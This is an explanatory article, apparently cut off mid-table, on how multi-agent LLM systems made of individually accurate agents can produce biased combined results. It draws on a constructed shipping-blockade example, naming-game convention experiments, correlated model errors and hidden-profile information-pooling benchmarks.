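# How groups of accurate AI agents produce biased results

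## What does it mean for accurate agents to form a biased system?

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that use one another's outputs or contribute to a combined result. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in steps. It takes instructions, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, and uses the results to choose its next step. In most current systems, a large language model (LLM) makes that choice. An LLM is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word.

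A system of accurate agents can have a bias of its own. System-level bias is a repeated error or lean in one direction in the agents' combined output, and it shows only over many runs or cases. Individual bias is the same kind of error or lean in one agent on its own. A team of agents that advises on political risk might put the chance of war, blockade or sanctions too low in report after report, even though every agent does well when tested alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers mostly test agents in isolation, so they can easily miss system-level bias.

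### Four ways of joining agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent system by its agents, their environment, the paths messages can take, and the policy that turns many outputs into one. Designs differ mainly in the paths and the policy.

The simplest design gives several agents the same task, keeps them from seeing each other's work, and combines their answers with a fixed rule such as a majority vote or an average. In a discussion, the agents read each other's work. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), three agents first write separate analyses, then each reconsiders the task in a second round after reading the others' analyses, and a vote decides the answer. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, a step known as a hand-off. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) describes a chain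 of four agents, in which a planner drafts a plan, a solver carries it out, a critic reviews the solution, and a judge gives the final answer. The same paper describes another design, in which specialists in mathematics, science and code work in parallel and a coordinating agent, often called an orchestrator, merges their findings and writes the answer.

The arrangement of agents can greatly affect how well a system performs. Kim, Gu and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Compared with a single agent, specialist agents directed by an orchestrator raised the average score on a financial-analysis benchmark by 80.8%. Isolated agents whose answers an aggregator only joined together lowered the average score on a planning benchmark by 70%. These scores measure how often a system succeeds or fails, but a system can fail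 often without its errors tending in one direction.

### Bias, random error and calibration

A system's bias on a single case is its average error over repeated runs, E[output − truth]. Random error is the scatter of the runs around their own average. The expected squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance of the runs. Suppose a shipment will arrive 10 days late. A system that returns 6, 7 and 8 days has a bias of −3 days and little scatter, while one that returns 4, 10 and 16 days has no bias and a lot of scatter. Averaging more runs brings the second system's result closer to 10, but the first system's result stays around 7.

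Judging forecasts of events takes more care, because the truth is either 1 (it happened) or 0 (it did not). A 20% forecast of a blockade may have been sound even if the blockade happened, so researchers average over many cases. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and calculated the mean of forecast minus outcome for each. The means were +0.118, +0.071 and +0.140 respectively, so all three models overstated the chance of "yes" on average. They also did so on geopolitical questions, by an average of 0.074. Researchers therefore can't assume that LLMs tend to understate danger, and have to measure which way a system is biased.

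An average over cases can also hide errors that cancel. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) splits each answer's error into the model's overall bias, a further error that the model repeats on that question, and a random remainder. A model that always overestimates small quantities and underestimates large ones can have an overall bias near zero. Any claim of bias should therefore name the class of cases it covers.

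The split between consistent and random error also depends on the formula used. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, measures what share of a model's error varies from sample to sample. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that on multiple-choice questions, this formula counts all of the error as variance whenever the model's most frequent answer is correct, no matter how rarely it gives a different answer. The mean signed error that Spiro used does not have this problem.

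Calibration is a separate property. In the weather example of *Calibeating* (2022), a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Someone who gives 10% every year for an event that happens in one year out of ten is calibrated, but the forecasts give no warning of the years when it happens. *On Individual Risk* (2014) makes the same point with a forecaster whose crystal ball lets her always forecast 0 or 1 and always be right. A check of overall calibration does not distinguish her from much worse forecasters.

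A calibrated forecaster has a mean signed error of zero over all cases, but a forecaster with a mean signed error of zero may not be calibrated. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance to events that occur 10% of the time and a 70% chance to events that occur 90% of the time. If there are equal numbers of each, the errors of +20 and −20 points cancel, though neither forecast is calibrated.

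Researchers also use the word "bias" for three different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others. In forecasting, it means error against a known truth. In naming-game experiments, where agents must settle on a common word, it means a tendency to favor one of several equally good options. No single choice is wrong, so the bias is visible only in how often each option is chosen over many runs. In work on fairness, it means unequal treatment of groups of people, so a system could be unbiased in this sense and still underestimate every blockade risk. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) had LLMs debate cases from income and credit datasets. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had a bias score above 0.13, although no member scored above 0.115. The gap is small, but an average of the members' scores could not exceed the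 highest of them. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) tracks stereotypes of social groups as they pass between agents, and reports that communication can amplify them more than threefold.

### A constructed example: the strait

In this invented example, a manufacturer is considering a supplier whose goods pass through a strait, and wants to know how likely a blockade is within the year. Five agents advise on the choice, one each for demand, cost, logistics, finance and politics. A blockade occurred in one in ten comparable past years. This 10% is the base rate, the frequency of an event before considering evidence about the specific case.

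The logistics agent finds that carriers are rerouting ships. Suppose they do this in 60% of years with a blockade and 20% of years without one. Rerouting is then three times as likely if a blockade is coming, which is a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3. The base rate of 10% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives updated odds of 3 to 9, or a 25% probability of a blockade.

The same step is an addition on the log-odds scale, where a probability p is written as ln(p/(1−p)). The base rate is −2.20, the evidence adds ln 3 = 1.10, and the sum of −1.10 corresponds to 25%. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. The finance agent knows that insurers have raised their war-risk premiums, and the politics agent knows of a naval exercise near the strait. If each of these signs is as strong as the rerouting, all three together give log-odds of −2.20 + 3 × 1.10 = 1.10, or 75%.

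| Agent | Evidence about a blockade | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability on that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | none | 1 | 10% |
| Cost | none | 1 | 10% |
| Logistics | carriers reroute ships | 3 | 25% |
| Finance | insurers raise premiums | 3 | 25% |
| Politics | naval exercise | 3 | 25% |
| One agent with everything | all three signs | 27 | 75% |

The last row is the full-information benchmark, the answer a single agent would give if it had all the group's evidence. It rests on the assumption that the three signs are independent once we know whether a blockade is coming. Real carriers and insurers read the same news, so a real benchmark would probably be below 75%.

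### Five things "accurate" can mean

Calling each of these agents accurate may mean that it is neutral when tested alone. The politics agent might return estimates such as 22%, 25% and 28% over many runs, with an average of exactly 25%. But this test includes no messages from other agents, so it can't show what the agent would return after reading four reports that describe the route as normal.

An agent may also be accurate in the sense that its answer is right given its own evidence. All five agents in the table are accurate in this sense, but their combined answer is still badly wrong. Their estimates of the probability of a blockade have a mean of 19% and a median of 25%, while their combined evidence supports 75%. If they vote on whether a blockade is more likely than not, all five vote no. The agents have not influenced one another. The error comes entirely from combining their answers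 instead of their evidence.

An agent can also be right in the live run until it reads the others' answers. Suppose the five first drafts match the table and the agents then discuss them. The logistics, finance and politics agents treat the two estimates of 10% as evidence of calm, though these reflect only the base rate and no knowledge of the strait. Each of the three lowers its estimate from 25% to 15%, and the average falls from 19% to 13%. This difference of −6 points is the interaction effect, which is the system's output when agents interact minus its output when the same agents answer independently under the same combining rule.

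Calibrated agents can also form a system with a subtler bias. Each agent in the example is calibrated over the long run if we also assume that a missing sign lowers its forecast correctly, here to about 5%. The plain average of five such forecasts then has a mean error of zero over all years, so a check over all years finds no bias. But in the years when all three signs appear, about three in a hundred, the average is always 19%, although three quarters of those years bring a blockade. The forecast is therefore too low in the dangerous years, when the purchasing manager needs the system most. In years with none of the signs, it is too high, at 7% where the evidence supports little more than 1%.

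Finally, each agent may be right on its own sub-question. The demand agent correctly forecasts orders of 40,000 units, the cost agent finds that the supplier is 8% cheaper, the logistics agent gives the right transit time, the finance agent gives the right premium, and the politics agent reports that no government has announced a closure. An orchestrator combines these answers into a recommendation and rates the political risk as low, although nobody asked any of the five agents how likely a blockade was. Testing each agent on its own job would not reveal the error, because the wrong judgment first appears in the final text.

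### Errors that the agents already share

A team of individually biased agents looks very similar from outside. Suppose all five agents run on models that learned from the same news archive, in which most crises over straits come to nothing, and each agent therefore starts from 4% instead of 10%. The team will unanimously underestimate the risk, but each agent would also underestimate it alone, so their interaction didn't create the bias. Computing the full-information benchmark with the same model also gives too low a figure, because starting at 4% leads to 53% after all three signs instead of the correct 75%.

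In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish "monoculture collapse", in which agents share failures because their models are similar, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors as they communicate. They also describe a simpler hypothetical failure, in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" in a chart as "105K" and the purchasing, production and logistics agents all act on the wrong number. In that example, one agent is inaccurate, and testing it on charts might have caught the problem.

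Individual models, at least older ones, do show bias on questions about conflict. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, gave two models a country name and a 30-day period and asked whether fatalities would rise past 130% of their recent level. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from four countries with heavy English-language news coverage per conflict event, and so missed all five escalations. Llama-3.3-70B answered yes in all 210 cases from seven countries with little coverage. A team of GPT-4o agents given only the same information would presumably have missed the same five escalations, however the team was organized.

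Fortuna and Bertalanič show arithmetically why a larger team does not help. If every agent's answer contains the same error, then the mean, the median and any other rule that shifts with its inputs keep that error in full, and adding agents shrinks only the random part. They tested this on estimation questions with known answers, using 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Using thirty copies of a model instead of one reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' answers to each question had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Larger models and forecasting tasks may behave differently, but the arithmetic still applies wherever all the agents share an error.

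Mixing models from different companies does less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against one third by chance, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors even across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found something similar for frontier models that judge other models' answers: on one benchmark the errors of judges from different providers correlated at 0.42, about as strongly as those of judges within Google's Gemini family, at 0.40. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.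 (One learns which model is best only after marking the answers, so the comparison is a little hard on the vote.)

The evidence on forecasts is weaker than it looks. Spiro reports that the three models' errors correlate at 0.77 on average and concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with noise. But errors also correlate because every forecast is compared with the same outcome. Two ideal forecasters who both give heads a 50% chance on each toss of a fair coin will have identical errors, though neither has a flaw. Some of the 0.77 must come from this effect, but we cannot tell how much from the figure alone.

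Shared error is hard to notice because it makes agents agree, and people take agreement as confirmation. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes this problem in oversight, where several agents check the work, all of them agree with high confidence, and the system appears to function as intended. Testing each agent alone on cases with known answers exposes the errors they share.

The two kinds of bias can also occur together. Suppose, for simplicity, that the correct risk in a year with no warning signs is 10%. If each agent alone returns 9% and the team returns 5% after a discussion, the agents' individual bias accounts for one percentage point of the error and their interaction accounts for the other four.

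## Can a group be biased when no agent shows bias on its own?

A group can be biased even when no agent shows bias on its own, at least when the agents have to agree on an arbitrary word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found this using the naming game, a simple model of how a group comes to share a convention. In the clearest case, agents whose first choices split almost evenly between two letters settled on the same letter in all 40 runs. Neither letter is correct, so the bias is a repeated preference, not an error.

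### The naming game

Researchers had already played the game with people and with simple simulated agents before they gave it to LLMs. A run goes as follows:

1. The program draws two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent picks a word from the same short list without seeing the other's pick.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds both picks and the payoff to its memory, which holds its last five rounds.
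5. The program draws another pair, and the game continues until almost every meeting ends in a match.

The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and doesn't mention a population. No agent earns anything extra when the whole group agrees. The program shuffles the list for every agent in every round, so a habit of picking the first item can't favor any word.

An agent's memory is empty in its first round. To test for individual bias, the researchers asked each model this first-round question thousands of times and counted the answers.

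### Neutral first choices, one-sided results

Flint Ashery and colleagues used populations of 24 agents, all running the same model. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a list of ten letters, every population settled on one letter, and some letters won far more often than others. But only Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no preference in their first choices from that list. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they mostly picked A from the start, so individual bias explains why their populations settled on A.

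A list of just two letters, Q and M, gives a cleaner test, because the first choices of all four models were statistically neutral.

| Model | First choices for M, with empty memory | Runs that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2,435 of 5,000 (48.7%) | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,079 of 10,000 (50.8%) | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,010 of 10,000 (50.1%) | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 of 10,000 (50.2%) | 26 of 40 |

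"Statistically neutral" means that a perfectly even chooser would quite often produce a split this uneven. It doesn't prove that the model has no lean, and in simulations of the game with simple agents, even a small fixed lean carries the whole group to the favored word. The extra 0.8 percentage points for M might therefore explain the Llama 3.1 result. They can't explain the Llama 3 result, because those agents picked M slightly less than half the time at first, yet M won every run.

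The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak, because a fair coin flipped 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Among the other pairs that the researchers tried with Llama 3, X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24, which could easily be chance.

If the 24 Llama 3.1 agents had simply voted for their first choices, M would have won about 53% of the time. After playing the game, they settled on M 100% of the time, so we estimate that the interaction added about 47 percentage points.

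### Mirror-image memories get unequal responses

The researchers traced the cause by giving Llama 3.1 different memories and recording which word it chose next. The agent kept the same word 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to the other player's word 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

If every agent always followed these habits, neither word would ever win. A match would change nothing, and a mismatch would make the two agents swap words, so the number of agents holding each word would stay the same. Those numbers can change only when agents depart from the habits, and by the third round these departures favor M. The table below shows how often an agent followed the habit, depending on which letter the habit called for.

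| The agent's last two rounds | Followed the habit when it called for M | Followed the habit when it called for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

In the first row, an agent plays M and meets Q, so it switches to Q, and then it meets M. If it followed the same habit, it would now return to M, and it does so 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, the agent returns to Q only 45.1% of the time. An agent with no preference for either letter would respond the same way to both histories, since they are identical except for the swap.

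The difference grows as agents keep playing. Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in the first round, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third, averaged over the memories agents are most likely to have. When more agents play M, more meetings end in a match on M, and agents almost never abandon a word that has just matched.

The group's bias doesn't seem to come from the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers repeated the test on the raw version of Llama 3.1 70B with two random six-character strings. The favored string received 50.6% of choices in the first round, 63.0% in the second and 59.2% in the third.

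An unequal response also makes one convention harder to overturn. The researchers let a population settle on a letter, then added agents that always played the other one. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one such agent was enough to overturn Q, but it took six to overturn M. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any such agents, but it took ten out of 24 to overturn M. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it took five out of 24 in either direction, which fits the weak evidence that its populations favored M.

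### Larger groups give more predictable results

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied whether the bias depends on the number of agents. They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his" or "short" and "tall". Many of the pairs were linked to social stereotypes.

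Running thousands of LLM agents would be expensive, so the researchers simulated them. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have 1,365 possible memories. For each one, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word, and the simulated agents drew their choices from these probabilities. In three test cases, the simulations closely matched runs in which the LLM generated every answer.

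They first ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times with 24 agents. The group's preference differed from the individual one in three ways:

- **Amplified:** Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o agents had a slight initial preference for "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that preference would suggest.
- **Induced:** agents with neutral first choices between "White" and "African" formed groups that favored "African".
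- **Reversed:** agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that favored "gay".

The direction of the bias also depended on the model. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although all four models made nearly the same first choices. GPT-4o groups of this size showed only mild biases, whereas Llama groups settled on the same word of a pair almost every time.

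As the groups grew, the favored word won more often, until it won every run that reached agreement. A few chance matches early on can decide the result for either word in a small group, but they cancel out in a large one, so the lean in the agents' responses determines the winner. The group size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents (Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White").

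A test on a small group can therefore mispredict both the direction and the strength of a larger group's bias. Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" when tested alone, and they favored "gay" only in groups of six or more. A developer who tested four agents and then deployed forty would have expected the opposite of the bias the larger group showed.

### The mathematics of a very large group

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the individual agents with the share of agents that have each possible memory. This is called a mean-field theory. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, it changes over time as follows:

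dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The sum counts the agents that arrive at memory k, and the term −x_k counts those that leave it.

A fixed point is a set of shares that no longer changes, such as a population in which every memory contains only M. It is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if a small disturbance grows, like a marble balanced on a dome.

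A smaller version of the game shows how the equation works. Suppose agents remember only one round, and let m be the share of picks that are M. Llama 3.1's measured responses in the second round were to pick M with probability 0.951 after playing Q and meeting M, 0.005 after playing M and meeting Q, 0.003 after a match on Q, and 0.990 after a match on M. The next share of M is then:

0.951(1 − m)m + 0.005m(1 − m) + 0.003(1 − m)² + 0.990m²

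Starting from m = 0.5, this gives 0.487. Repeating the step lowers the share further, until it stabilizes at about 0.06. By this calculation, a large population with a one-round memory would end up mostly on Q, whereas the real populations with a five-round memory settled on M every time. Flint Ashery and colleagues likewise note that forecasting from the second round would have given the wrong letter. Measuring only part of an agent's behavior isn't enough to predict even the direction of the group's bias.

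The full equation explains the three kinds of result Flint and colleagues saw. For Llama 3.1, agreement on "gay" is stable and agreement on "straight" is unstable, so a large group can only end at "gay". For GPT-4o, agreement on "White" and agreement on "African" are both stable, but more starting points lead to "African", including the one where every memory is empty. For Llama 3.1 with the pair "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, and large groups often never settled.

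### Is the bias emergent?

The answer depends on what "emergent" means. Flint Ashery and colleagues use the word for a pattern that spreads through a whole population from only local interactions, with no central authority. The agreement on M is emergent in this sense, because no agent saw more than its own last five meetings.

In a stronger sense, the question is whether a group can have a bias that nobody could work out from its members. The later simulations count against this, because Flint and colleagues calculated the groups' behavior from the stored responses of single agents. Each agent already responded unequally to mirror-image memories. The test for individual bias missed this because it used only the empty memory, one of the 1,365 possible memories.

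"No individual bias" therefore means only that an agent has no measurable lean before it interacts with other agents. The interaction still matters a great deal, because it creates the histories to which the agents respond unequally, and each unequal response changes the histories of other agents.

### Could the models be repeating their training data?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg published a critique arguing that the 2025 experiment's results could not be told apart from data leakage, in which models learn about such games in training and reproduce the known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer the critique's two objections in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*.

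Agents' habit of keeping a word once it has matched can hinder agreement across the group. Different pairs first match on different words, and if all of them kept their words, the population would stay divided. This is the reply to the objection that the habit makes agreement trivial.

The other objection is that LLMs recognize the game and follow a memorized script. When Barrie and Törnberg asked a model about the prompt, its answer described a coordination game, gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and predicted rapid convergence. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population. Every answer was one opponent, so the answers didn't describe the population-wide process that the experiment studied. They also argue that a memorized script can't explain why stubborn minorities overturn a settled convention, or why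 Llama 3.1 populations abandon Q without an outside push.

The critique somewhat weakens the claim that agreement arises spontaneously, since a model that can recognize the game may well coordinate more easily. It weakens the finding of bias much less, because nothing in the game's rules determines whether Q or M should win, and different models favor different words. The researchers also found biased agreement on pairs of random strings, which are unlikely to have appeared in any description of the game.

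Training must still be the source of the unequal responses in a broader sense, because everything a model does depends on its training. But this doesn't make the test of first choices more informative, since the test didn't detect the unequal responses.

### Predicting the group from its members

If the group's bias follows from the agents' responses, measuring those responses should be enough to predict it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this in a different setting. They placed 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small and older open-weight model, in simulated social networks. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too.

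The researchers first measured how a single agent responds. For each post, they asked the model 200 times whether it would share the post, for every combination of m sharers among k followed accounts. The fraction m/k was not enough to predict the answer. The agent shared with a probability of at most 1% when 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, but with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

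An agent in these networks gets a new chance to share whenever another account it follows has shared. If f(m, k) is the probability of sharing on a single occasion, then the probability that it has shared by the time m accounts have done so is:

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

A small chance of sharing adds up quickly over repeated occasions. An agent with a 10% chance on each of five occasions has a 41% chance of sharing at least once.

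Using the full set of measurements, Baumann and Starnini closely predicted how far posts spread in networks of real LLM agents, and how many initial sharers it took to set off a large cascade. When they averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predictions failed. Predicted sharing was too high for three of the four posts. For a post about gun rights in a sparse network, it was far too low, by up to half the population. An agent that followed three accounts, one of which had shared this post, shared it 82% of the time, but the averaged response was 45%.

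The success is partly due to the experiment's design, as the researchers acknowledge. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so a table of responses to those numbers describes them almost completely. Even so, building the table took about two million queries per post. Agents that remember earlier exchanges and read one another's reports face far more situations than anyone could test. The experiment covers one model and one prompt, but it shows that a useful test of a single agent has to include the social situation in which the agent will act.

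### Separating a model's lean from its pull toward agreement

Agents in a group can agree because they influence one another or because each would have given the same answer anyway. Two studies from 2026 separate these causes with a physics model of magnets, in which each atom points up or down in response to its neighbors and any outside magnetic field. When the model is applied to LLM agents, the field represents an LLM's own tendency to favor one answer, and the neighbors' influence represents its tendency to agree with other agents.

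Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied this model to debates in which agents see one another's answers and then update their own. Let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. Leaving out the random scatter of small groups, her equation for two options is:

m(next round) = tanh[(λz × m + h) / T]

Here h is the lean, λ is the strength of the pull toward agreement, and z is the number of other agents each agent sees. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

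An h/T of 0.05 on its own gives a split of 52.5% to 47.5%. Adding debate at that value moves the split to about 55% to 45% if λz/T is 0.5, and to about 94% to 6% if λz/T is 1.5. The change comes at around λz/T = 1, where the pull toward agreement becomes strong enough to sustain itself. In groups of three to ten agents, the change is gradual instead of sudden.

Okawa tested the model on 11 LLMs, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The agents chose between two symbols, or assigned tasks to a man's or a woman's name. As the equation predicts, a weak preference grew into near-unanimous agreement at low temperatures but not at high ones. Llama 3.1 models had almost no preference on the gender task but a clear tendency to agree, a combination that testing agents individually would miss.

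A low temperature makes even a single agent more one-sided. When the equation includes no pull toward agreement, a lean of h = 0.1 gives a 55% to 45% split at T = 1 and an 88% to 12% split at T = 0.1. Some of the difference between high-temperature and low-temperature debates would therefore appear even if the agents never saw one another's answers.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found groups in which the models' own lean mattered most. He arranged agents on a square grid, showed each one the yes/no states of its four neighbors, and asked which state it would like to have. The models were small ones, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. He then estimated both influences from this relation:

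log-odds of "yes" ≈ 2(h + Jk)

Here k is the number of neighbors with "yes" minus the number with "no", h is the lean, and J is the pull of each neighbor. In all three models, h was much larger than J. The pull was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, where J was about 0.35 and h was about 2.8. Four neighbors together can pull with a strength of up to 1.4, half the lean. According to the relation, such an agent would give its preferred answer about 94% of the time even if all four neighbors gave the opposite answer.

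These groups looked unanimous mostly because each agent already favored the same answer. Their bias is closer to the shared individual error described earlier than to the naming-game result, and testing one agent alone would have revealed most of it. In Okawa's debates, the agents' tendency to agree with each other mattered more, perhaps because many of her models were larger, or because her prompt told agents to update their answers after seeing the others'. The naming game encourages agreement even more strongly by rewarding agents for matching.

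### What arbitrary words can show about factual judgment

The naming game shows that a group can be consistently biased even when its members' first answers are not. It does not show that a group will misjudge a fact, because its agents have no evidence to weigh and earn points for matching one another whether or not a word is correct. Unlike an agent choosing between Q and M, an agent that has seen a report of a naval exercise has a reason to hold its position. We also cannot infer from the direction of a naming-game bias whether the same model would understate or overstate a risk. None of these experiments used a model released after 2025, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

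Some decisions inside a factual task resemble the naming game, though. Suppose the manufacturer's five agents have to describe a 25% risk of a blockade in one word, and either "moderate" or "elevated" would be acceptable. If their instructions reward consistent wording, they could settle on "moderate" in almost every report, even though each agent alone uses the two words equally often. The estimate would still be 25%, but the purchasing manager would almost always read the calmer word.

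An agent whose estimate looks neutral when tested alone may still respond unequally to calm and alarming messages. Suppose that the politics agent lowers its estimate from 25% to 15% when two colleagues describe the route as normal. In another run, two colleagues send equally informative messages that describe the route as dangerous. An equally strong response on the log-odds scale would raise the estimate from 25% to 39%, but the agent raises it only to 30%. Even if alarming and reassuring messages were equally common, the agent would pass on more reassurance than alarm to its colleagues in the next round.

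## Why does evidence held by one agent fail to reach the decision?

In the strait example, the logistics, finance and politics agents each know of one warning sign, and the three signs together support a 75% risk of a blockade. The decision-maker can miss a sign because the agent that knows about it never mentions it. Even if that agent does mention it, another agent can leave it out when summarizing the discussion or passing the work on.

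### Facts that only one agent knows

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published experiments on how groups of people leave evidence unmentioned, using a task now called a hidden profile. In this task, the facts that everyone knows favor a wrong answer. Each member also has facts that nobody else knows, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling them. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents tell each other, cites a 2012 meta-analysis of hidden-profile experiments. The meta-analysis found that groups talk much more about facts everyone knows than about facts only one member knows, and that they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

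Stasser and Titus described the cause as biased sampling, and a simple formula shows how it works. Suppose each agent that knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. If n agents know the fact, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows (p = 0.3), a fact known to all five agents in the strait example comes up 83% of the time, while a fact known only to the politics agent comes up 30% of the time, even though no agent prefers shared facts. The chance that all three warning signs come up is 0.3³, or less than 3%.

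### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested LLM agents on 65 hidden-profile tasks, a collection they call HiddenBench. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that must evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City's hotels have supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

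- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the villagers should drive to North Hill. No private fact is enough to show this alone. The high river is dangerous because of the dam, and the fire matters because of where the truck was going.

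The prompt limits each message to one or two sentences, so an agent can easily leave a fact out. Each agent in this task has seven shared facts and one private one. If each agent picked two of its eight facts at random for a message, its private fact would appear 25% of the time, while each shared fact would appear in at least one of the four agents' messages 68% of the time.

Li and colleagues first tested people and GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tasks. People with partial information chose correctly 12.5% of the time before any discussion and 38.5% after a 15-minute group chat, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% when they had all the facts from the start.

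The full test covered 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. On average, 30.1% of agents chose correctly after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 39.4%. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy, and GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in a group than alone with all the facts. The GPT-5 variants did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini, so a model that reasons well alone does not necessarily pool facts well.

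On average, the groups did slightly worse than guessing. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) count 59 tasks with three options and six with four, so random guessing would score about 33%. The agents' errors therefore weren't random. The shared facts drew agents toward a particular wrong answer.

That is partly a result of how Li and colleagues designed the benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and they kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with partial facts before discussion. The benchmark therefore measures how groups perform when the shared facts mislead them, but not how often this happens in practice.

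### Why the agents did not pool their facts

To find the cause, Li and colleagues changed one feature of the discussion at a time, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

| Discussion among four GPT-4.1 agents | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Prompt says that agents have different information | 36.7% |
| Prompt tells agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
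| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| For comparison: a single agent with all the facts | 73.3% |

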